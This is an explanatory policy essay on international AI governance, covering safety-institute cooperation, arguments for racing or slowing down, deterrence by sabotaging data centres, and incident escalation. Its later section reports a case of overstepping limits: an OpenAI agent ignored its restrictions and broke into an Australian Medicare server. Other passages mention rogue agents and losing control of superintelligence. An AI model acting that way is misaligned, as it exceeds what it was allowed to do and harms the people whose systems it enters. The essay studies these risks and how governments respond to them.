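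The published lists of participants in the second and third tests include nine members but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are. The network also cannot require anyone to share a model. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute published its findings six days later. The British government has put £360 million into the institute, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

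Most countries will never have an institute like Britain's, so they have a lot to gain from its results. Much of the sharing happens between pairs of countries. Britain and Australia have agreed to share research and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents leak data during ordinary office work.

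In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, about 20 months after its first meeting. The guidance explains to outside evaluators how to choose tests, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to test a model, but not what a government should do about a bad result. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, and Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that what happens when its researchers find a serious risk is among the most consequential choices it faces.

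### Learning from each other's failures

If an AI agent in one country finds a way around its restrictions, a report of the incident could help companies and agencies elsewhere prevent the same failure. The report is most useful when they run the same model or a similar one, as they often do. It also has to arrive before the failure is repeated, and the sender must not expect to be harmed by sending it. A company may fear lawsuits, and a government may fear revealing a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

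Countries also need to agree on what to report. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies and governments do not disclose. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with a common definition of an AI incident, so that national reporting systems can exchange data. Governments would then have to decide how serious an incident must be to require a report, what the report must contain and who receives it.

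An agreed definition costs a government very little, even if the other party is a rival. Other kinds of cooperation are riskier.

### What rivals can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues name four ways working with a rival on AI safety could backfire. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance. It might help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it. Working together might expose other secrets, such as weak points in the electricity grid. The rival might also use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

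They then consider four areas of research in turn.

| Area | What rivals might share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips and data-centre security, or a hidden flaw lets one side cheat |
| Protocols | Definitions of an incident, safety frameworks, security standards | One side steers the standards to favour its own companies |
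| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computers | A partner uses the computers to build something dangerous |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false statements | Tests for weapons skills reveal secrets or show how to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim already made, so it can be designed to reveal little else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others observe their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

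Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Safety techniques for AI may be harder to separate from the systems they protect.

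Test methods are usually among the safer things to share, but methods for bringing out a model's full abilities are an exception, because a rival could use them to improve its own systems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers and has since become part of how some reasoning models work.

The network's new guidance covers this kind of method. Sharing it among ten friendly governments is less contentious than sharing it with China, which would give some of them a reason to object if China asked to join the more sensitive tests. As a compromise, the Canadian institute has suggested that evaluators in general publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data and details of successful jailbreaks.

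Bucknall and colleagues base their ranking on reasoning and a few historical cases. They don't measure how much capability participants gave away in past projects, and they leave the benefits of each area for later research. Their paper can help a government that already wants to cooperate choose where to start, but it doesn't show that cooperating is worth the risk.

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI safety without waiting for their governments to do so. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

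### What the global reports and meetings can require

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared account of the evidence. The British government led the work on the first version, published in May 2024. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part, along with the EU and the UN. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. The reports summarise research on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. They leave policy to governments, which don't have to act on the reports or reply to them.

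A UN General Assembly resolution created two more institutions in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report. The resolution calls for the report to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies and others, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. The panel can't inspect a laboratory or demand data about an incident, and the Dialogue can't bind the governments that attend.

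These bodies may still be useful. A minister judging whether a foreign warning is plausible can check it against a report that their own government helped prepare. A small country without an AI institute gets expert advice that it couldn't afford to commission. The UN meetings also include the many countries outside the network of institutes.

But protecting foreigners and keeping companies from leaving both require rules that governments follow, and none of these bodies can supply such rules. Abiri thinks the belief in an AI race has reduced international efforts to statements of principle. It may also be that governments agreed to the reports and meetings because these commit nobody to anything.

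### Slowing down together

The most ambitious argument for cooperation is that no developer or country wants to slow down alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply it to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a mistake.

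If a rival believes a country's AI project could produce a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, it has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A finished system would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if the country lost control of it. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the courts, parliament and everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

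Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

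That low figure depends on holding back alone being only slightly worse than a race. If a rival with superintelligence could do whatever it liked to a country without it, holding back alone might be worth −20. The country would then need to be 72% sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race would be almost as ruinous, and if a race were worth −19, the figure would fall back to 11%. So the main question is how much worse it is for a country to hold back alone than to race.

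In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10%.

*The Manhattan Trap* is weakest in assuming that the decisive advantage is real and that governments understand it and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman say openly that they don't argue for either assumption. A government that competes over AI for economic reasons, or expects its military benefits to spread gradually, need not accept their conclusion. They also think AI arms control in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A superintelligence project would be easier to spot,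 since it would need enormous data centres, but they admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

People in the industry have made less extreme arguments for slowing down together, including in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from employees of frontier AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI systems improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry". According to ANI, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally.

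Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company made such a promise about how fast it would develop AI. A company that lets in an evaluator gives up some secrecy and staff time, but one that slows down alone could lose its position, which is why coordination is supposed to be necessary for slowing down.

Slowing down together requires everyone near the frontier to take part, including companies in other countries, and developers to use the extra time to make their systems safer. People can support it without believing that AI would give anyone a decisive military advantage. The proposal also suits the companies making it, because an agreed pace would tend to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. That doesn't make it wrong, but competitors and foreign governments will probably want more than the leading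 companies' assurance that the pace is fair.

Some people who want countries to cooperate would still oppose a joint project to build advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, and that current methods won't achieve it. An international team would use the same methods, so its system would be as deadly as a company's. Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to agree not to build superintelligence at all.

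Such a ban would need enforcement. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2023 article in which Yudkowsky urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", but they think a strike would probably be unnecessary, because a government that understood the danger wouldn't want to build the system.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the problem, scientists on a joint project could stop when a test went badly, because they would have no rival close behind. That would be enough only if the tests revealed the danger in time and the governments paying for the project let it stop.

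## What is the case for competing instead?

People who want their country to compete usually accept that AI could be dangerous, but they think being ahead of a rival protects a country better than any promise from that rival.

The American government is the most important advocate of competition. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration said the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It wants to cut regulation, build data centres and power supplies faster, and sell American AI to allies so that they don't come to depend on China. It also wants to keep advanced chips from its rivals, and is prepared to use tariffs against allies that supply those rivals instead.

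The plan also contains a good deal of safety work. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which has the plan's full text, acknowledges that engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It calls for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. The administration treats all this as work America does for itself.

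The White House's science and technology director told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI," according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The United States still signed the summit's declaration, as did China and the EU, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

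Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help deal with the risks, as reported in the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Later that month he said the race would have a winner and a loser and no "second place", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

The case for competing depends on AI being different from most earlier inventions. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks who won the race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. The case for racing is much stronger if AI can improve itself or win wars, but those possibilities also make people worry about losing control of it.

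### Using a lead to buy time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead would make AI safer. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and then improve very quickly, so developers would have little time to learn how to control each new system. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on safety and still be in front, but one two months ahead could not.

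A lead only helps if the leader spends the extra time on safety. Trump has instead treated America's lead as a reason not to act. Mint reports that when he explained why he hadn't wanted to cooperate much with China on AI, he said, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Even a government that wanted to use its lead this way would struggle to, because no single company holds the whole lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, but the best American company is only three weeks ahead of the next. If that company stopped for three months, it would fall behind its American competitors, although all the American companies could stop for that long and stay ahead of China. Aschenbrenner's argument for beating China therefore also supports coordination among American companies.

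David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, thinks companies that find their unreleased models frightening should slow down on their own. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also accuses Anthropic's chief executive of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. His advice fits the pauses of summer 2026, when companies stopped some work voluntarily. It is less useful when a company would fall behind its rivals by slowing down and other people would suffer most of the harm if it didn't.

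The time a lead provides may also be short. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that a rival four months behind puts the Americans "on a clock". If the rival then releases its models openly, terrorists and hostile states get any dangerous ability four months after the leader does. Governments could spend those months repairing software or preparing hospitals, but the lead would not stop the ability from spreading.

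### Keeping an authoritarian government from winning

Aschenbrenner's other main reason for racing is to keep the Chinese Communist Party from building superintelligence first. A dictatorship depends on soldiers and police to obey orders, and sometimes they refuse. If machines did their work and AI systems watched everyone, a dictator might never lose power. Many people who dislike the idea of a race still find this argument hard to dismiss.

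The forum essay *China won't win the AI race* calls the argument sloppy but accepts that, with carefully chosen assumptions, it can justify racing if coordination fails. The essay adds that anyone who believes the argument should deeply regret the race and do everything possible to get out of it.

The case for racing depends most on how a Chinese victory compares with a disaster. Suppose racing raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both countries from 5% to 15%, but also raises America's chance of finishing first, if there is no disaster, from 60% to 80%. Score an American victory at 100 and a disaster at 0. If a Chinese victory is worth 40 to Americans, racing averages 74.8 and proceeding carefully averages 72.2. If it is worth 60, racing averages 78.2 and proceeding carefully averages 79.8. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about racing, because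 one expects life under Chinese leadership to be worse than the other does.

The calculation may make racing look better than it is. It assumes that American democracy would survive an American victory, which Katzke and Futerman doubt, and it leaves out the possibility of an agreement under which neither country builds the system. Also, if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters which government funded it.

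### Promises nobody can check

Opponents of AI treaties fear that honest countries would slow down and dishonest ones would catch up. They fear a repeat of what happened under the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The United States had already given up its own.

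Checking compliance with an AI treaty could be harder than with many arms agreements. An article in the magazine UN Today calls verification "close to impossible" for a technology so difficult to define, measure and monitor. Leicht thinks the difficulty is mainly political, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025). Inspectors might need to see a company's training methods, chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Researchers have found technical ways to do some of these checks, but Leicht doubts that suspicious governments would trust the checks with their most valuable secrets.

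But inspectors wouldn't have to catch every cheat. If a country gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 4 if caught, cheating loses on average whenever the chance of detection is above 20%. The larger difficulty is making sure the penalty deters. A country that expected its secret project to give it control of the world wouldn't worry much about sanctions afterwards, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

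This objection is therefore much stronger against limits on development than against sharing warnings or test methods, where a country gains little by cheating. Even the UN Today article describes shared incident reporting and a coalition of major powers as realistic.

### Slow negotiations and different rules

Leicht's second reason to expect little from treaties is that governments keep changing their minds about AI. The EU began its AI Act as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became important to voters and the economy, heads of government reopened questions that officials had settled, and the law almost failed. A global treaty would take longer to negotiate, so governments would have more time to change their minds.

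He also thinks the main parties have little reason to agree. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, and the middle powers have little leverage over it.

Negotiators who need everyone's consent also tend to settle on the weakest rule. Suppose one country wants to hold back new models for six months of testing, another for two months, and a third not at all. If all three must agree, there will be no delay.

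Governments can avoid some of this by not requiring unanimity. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing controls for every member without a new treaty. A minimum standard can also leave countries free to set stricter ones. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network of bodies instead of a central institution and argues that only this form of cooperation can keep up with AI. But a looser structure doesn't guarantee speed. The safety institutes already have such a network, and it took about 20 months to complete its first guidance.

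Leicht wants countries to prepare narrow agreements that leaders can adopt quickly once a crisis has given them a reason to cooperate. He isn't arguing that countries should race. In 1922, Britain and the United States agreed to limit their navies when Britain could no longer afford the competition and America had little use for more ships. Chatham House similarly concluded in 2026 that lasting AI governance may emerge only when doing nothing is clearly worse politically than coordinating.

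He has been partly right so far. In September 2026, after a summer of rogue AI agents, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, the kind of small, reactive deal he expected. He was too pessimistic about the middle powers' interest, as the Finnish-Norwegian call shows, although they still have little leverage.

Another argument is that the world learns more if countries try different rules. If one country requires doctors to check every AI diagnosis and another lets hospitals decide, researchers can compare how many patients each approach harms, which they couldn't do under a single global rule. Kratsios also says that AI governance "must be local", because people in different places have different needs.

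Letting each country try its own rules works for many uses of AI, but it suits frontier models badly, because their faults can harm people in other countries and nobody can learn much from an experiment that ends in a catastrophe. Countries also have to cooperate by sharing their results if others are to learn from them. The American government doesn't fully accept the argument at home. According to AGORA's copy of the Action Plan, the government wants to steer federal AI funding away from states with AI laws it considers burdensome, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones.

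### What would safety rules cost?

If safety rules slowed American companies enough, China might overtake them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Alexander, 2025) accepts that America should win and tries to estimate how much the rules would slow it down.

He starts with recent American bills, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report bad results to the government. He estimates that two non-profits that do similar tests have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same and at least $25 billion to train a future model, which puts the cost of testing at 0.1% of the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about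 1%. He adds another 1% for the next likely demands, which are outside audits and a way to check the location of chips.

Alexander estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China. If rules raise the cost of training by 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. He also considers a much higher cost. If ten rules each added 10% to the original cost, training would cost twice as much, and the advantage would fall to five times.

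Selling chips to China would matter far more. Alexander cites projections by IFP of how much computing power each country would add in 2026.

| What happens to American chips | New American computing power for each unit added in China |
|---|---|
| No smuggling or sales to China | 31 |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 |
| The United States also allows sales of advanced chips | About 2 |

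He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, have also favoured looser chip controls. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its older but still powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

The safety rules might even help America compete. A data centre secured against an escaping AI system is also harder for spies to enter, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. The administration's Action Plan already calls for exploring location checks, which are on Alexander's list of safety demands.

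The size of the American advantage in computing power is less certain. In May 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the American share of the AI computing clusters in its database at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. That is a ratio of five to one, but the database covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also put the ratio at five to one in 2025, half of Alexander's figure. Both countries have since added a great deal of computing power. According to Kratsios, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

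More computing power doesn't translate directly into a longer lead. The AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind, whereas Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one or two years. The difference matters if a rule adds more delay than expense. A law that delayed every new model by three months for testing would use up at least half of a three-to-six-month lead, but only an eighth of a two-year lead.

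Alexander's case is therefore convincing for the bills he discusses but doesn't cover stricter proposals. A limit on the computing power used in training would take away the advantage he relies on, and the more data centres America built, the more it would lose from the limit. He replies that most people who want a pause want China to join it, but that answers the fear of losing the race only if China joins and complies.

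### How far is China racing?

China's government presents itself as the supporter of cooperation. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. These objections are clearly aimed at American chip controls.

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* in July 2025, three days after the American plan. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, the Chinese plan seeks global coordination on testing AI for risks, responding to incidents and making systems more transparent. China wants rules based on consensus and centred on the UN, while the United States wants an alliance built around American technology. The Chinese plan also demands "respect for national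 sovereignty", and Kratsios likewise refuses to sacrifice national self-determination, so neither government seems eager to admit foreign inspectors.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the conference where China released its plan, and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials said it would encourage joint innovation, help poorer countries gain access to AI, and coordinate governance. Much of this is about sharing the technology rather than safety. Leicht had predicted a few months earlier that countries would avoid a Chinese-led process for fear of losing American chips and models. The 29 countries that signed the organisation's founding agreement in July 2026 were evidently willing to take some risk, though signing is less risky than following rules that Washington opposes.

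These documents also serve China's interests. A country that is behind in AI gains from shared technology and rules against monopolies, and an organisation based in Shanghai would give China influence over the standards other countries adopt.

China's domestic policies give a better idea of what it is racing for. In 2017, the government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using the technology, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Alexander calls the strategy "fast follow", meaning that China accepts a gap of a year or two in its best models, works on making its own chips, and tries to get ahead by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons.

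He infers that most Chinese leaders, with the exception of Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, don't believe in superintelligence, since they would otherwise find that gap intolerable. The inference is weak because a government that badly wanted superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips would also have to follow as fast as it could and make the most of weaker models.

China is certainly competing in chips, industry and military technology, but there is less evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence first. If it is mostly following the United States, the Americans have more control over the pace than they would in a race. A follower learns from the leader's discoveries, so China would probably slow down somewhat if America did. If America stopped for six months, it might therefore lose less than six months of its lead. It would still lose some, and Chinese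 leaders could decide to push harder if they saw a chance to get ahead.

### Restraint by threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes another way to avoid a disastrous race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that countries can hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

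Suppose China learns that an American laboratory is about to let thousands of AI systems improve one another with little human supervision. China has reason to stop the work, whether it fears being disarmed or fears a system that nobody can control. It could begin by spying on the project, then get an insider to corrupt the training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. America could do the same to a Chinese project. Each side knows this, so neither expects to finish such a project or has much reason to start one.

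Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this situation largely exists already, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke them and by building data centres away from cities. Countries would continue to compete without pursuing the forbidden projects. They would also cooperate where their interests match, for example in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

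The proposal is attractive because it needs little trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on fear of a rival's attack to achieve much of what an agreement would. Katzke and Futerman begin from the same fear, but conclude that the two countries should agree not to build the system.

Deterrence requires both sides to know which actions will provoke a response. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI research becomes automated gradually. If American companies let AI systems do a quarter of their research this year and half of it next year, China might not know when to respond, and America might not know it had gone too far until China attacked.

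An attack also might not delay a project for long, because engineers can keep copies of a model in several places and start again, or move the project underground. A country that expected its rival to do this would be tempted to attack early, while the data centre was still exposed. A rival might also not believe the threat to bomb, since the government making it would be risking nuclear war to delay a project by perhaps a few months. Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that spying and quiet sabotage carry less risk and would come before bombing. But secret sabotage looks much like an ordinary breakdown, so a country might not notice the warning, or might blame its rival for an accident. After the hacks by AI agents in 2026, it might also blame a foreign government for an attack that nobody ordered.

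Deterrence also fits badly with the claim that AI agreements are impossible to verify. To threaten the right project at the right time, a government must see what its rival is building and judge how dangerous it is. If its spies can do that, they can also catch many treaty violations. If they can't, the government may miss a secret project or start a conflict over a harmless one.

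## How would one national body reduce delay?

Even governments that compete over AI may need to reach each other within hours, for example to explain that a runaway agent carried out an attack that nobody ordered. Six things have to happen before such a warning can help, and each takes time.

In the earlier example of AI agents stealing passwords from hospital networks, someone first has to notice the thefts. That person, who may work for a hospital or the company that runs the model, then has to report them to a government. The report has to reach an agency that can deal with it. That agency usually has to clear its response with others, such as the health ministry and the government's lawyers. The government has to tell other countries whose hospitals are at risk. Finally, someone has to fix the software or cut off the agents' access.

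A single body can most easily shorten the search for the right agency, because everyone would contact the same one. It can speed up clearance if it has the power to set deadlines for other agencies. It can warn other countries sooner if it already knows its counterparts there and is allowed to speak for its government. It can do much less to get problems noticed sooner, because that depends on the people who run the systems. Whether companies report promptly depends mostly on the law, and how quickly a country acts depends on who can give orders.

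### Counting links and days

The numbers in the following two illustrations are hypothetical.

Suppose ten countries each have six agencies that handle some part of AI, such as cyber security, health or policing. Ten countries make 45 pairs, and within each pair, any of one country's six agencies may need to contact any of the other's six. That makes 45 × 36, or 1,620, possible links across borders. If each country names one body, there are 45 links.

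The real saving is smaller, because each national body would still need links to the six agencies at home, which brings the total to 105. Most of the 1,620 links would also go unused, since a health regulator rarely needs to call a foreign police force, and police forces already have their own channels. A single body helps most when an incident fits no existing channel and an official might otherwise spend the first day finding out whom to call.

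Suppose a foreign government asks for an answer that five agencies must approve, and each agency takes three days. If they work one after another, the answer takes 15 days. If they all work at the same time, it takes three. If a contact point spends a day forwarding the request to the first agency and the agencies still work one after another, it takes 16.

The contact point could instead send the request to all five agencies at once, and the answer might then take four days. But the lawyers may want to see the cyber agency's findings before they start, and the health ministry may want to see what the lawyers think. A contact point can't stop them from waiting for each other. Even when they work at the same time, the country can't answer until the slowest agency finishes, so if one agency needs ten days, the answer takes ten days.

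A coordinating body could give all five agencies two days to reply, then answer without input from any that missed the deadline. The time saved therefore comes from the power to set deadlines, and a new point of contact adds little by itself. However, an agency that has two days instead of three may miss something, and a false warning could make other governments slower to believe the next one. A sole regulator wouldn't have to ask other agencies, but its answer could still be delayed if its own engineers and lawyers had to review it in turn.

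### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without logging in, read some internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

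Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. The times below are Australian.

| Stage | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices | 19 June | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the government | 12 August | 10 September, 2.42 am | 29 days |
| Someone opens the email | 10 September, 2.42 am | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35 hours |
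| The agency confirms the fault and takes the portal offline | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 15 September, 6 pm | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 15 September | 19 September | 4 days |

The first two stages add up to 83 days. The Australian government counts 84, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, because it uses the California date of the breach, 18 June.

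OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It then wrote to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, which Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, admitted that the agency could handle the inbox better and said the inbox attracts hoaxes, Tom's Hardware reports.

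The cyber security team opened the email on a Friday afternoon and began checking the fault on Monday. On Tuesday, specialists who test systems by attacking them helped confirm it. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm that day and took the portal offline 34 minutes later.

### What could a single body have changed?

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and 83 of them had passed before the government received the email. A national body that only handled incoming reports could have shortened the delay by at most five and a half days, even if it worked perfectly.

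One national body could have avoided most of the delay. If someone had read the email at 2.42 on Thursday morning, they could have called Services Australia's cyber operations centre, which already worked around the clock. Staff took about a day and a half to confirm the fault once they began. On that timetable, the portal could have gone offline on Friday 11 September, four days earlier than it did. But Services Australia could have got much the same result by checking its own inbox at night and at weekends.

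OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than the public inbox. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A named AI body would have removed any excuse for using the inbox, but it could not have made the company write sooner.

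Other agencies found out late. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up earlier that year, learned of the breach only on 19 September, after someone in Gallagher's office asked Services Australia whether the institute was involved. The staffer wanted to tell the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". The National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach the same day.

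The confusion didn't keep the portal open, because Services Australia had taken it offline four days earlier on its own authority, but it looks like the kind of confusion a single body should prevent. The late notice probably mattered more for understanding the model than for closing the portal. Staff at an AI safety institute would want to know why the agent had ignored its restrictions and whether it had done the same elsewhere, and they lost more than a week in which to ask OpenAI.

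Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. They belonged to a national health agency, a crime statistics office in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. An official at any of these offices would have seen only one odd event on one website. A body that received all the reports could have recognised them as the same incident on the first day. However, two of the offices belong to state governments, so a national body would need the states to agree to report to it.

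It was also unclear who was responsible for following up. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Several agencies and ministers' offices knew about the breach by then. They may have decided together that it was not a police matter, or each may have left the decision to someone else.

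A more charitable explanation for the slow pace is that officials did not consider the incident urgent. Services Australia graded its impact as "low", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called its direct effects minor. Officials might have moved much faster if patients' records had been at risk. A national body that used the same grades might also have let a minor fault wait over the weekend.

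That would be a mistake if AI shortens the time that governments have to respond. In June 2026, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said this time had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, HeadTopics reports. He doesn't seem to have given a source, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But if 10 hours is even roughly right, the email sat unopened for about three times as long as attackers would have needed to use a fault like this one.

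The longest stage was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. Services Australia didn't notice either, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* describes an earlier audit that rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". A government with limited money might therefore cut more delay by improving how its agencies monitor their own networks than by creating a new body. Australia's official advice similarly tells agencies to deal with faster attacks by fixing basic security, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

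### When should a country tell the others?

A national body that learned of the Medicare breach would have had to decide whether to warn other governments. Debating this afresh each time would add delay, which rules agreed in advance could avoid.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for officials to apply in order. The criteria draw on rules for health, finance, cyber security and nuclear safety, and on existing AI laws.

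| Criterion | What officials have to decide |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's role | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? |
| 3. Immediate danger | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
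| 5. Harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it take more than one country? |
| 7. Permanence | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that other systems or countries may share? |

Each incident has three possible outcomes. Officials discard it for international purposes if AI didn't help cause it, if it is out of scope, or if it meets none of the later criteria. They send an alert if other countries could use the information or the help but the harm isn't severe. They escalate, which means asking for a coordinated international response, if the harm is severe and spreading across borders. They also escalate at once if the incident meets the third criterion, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

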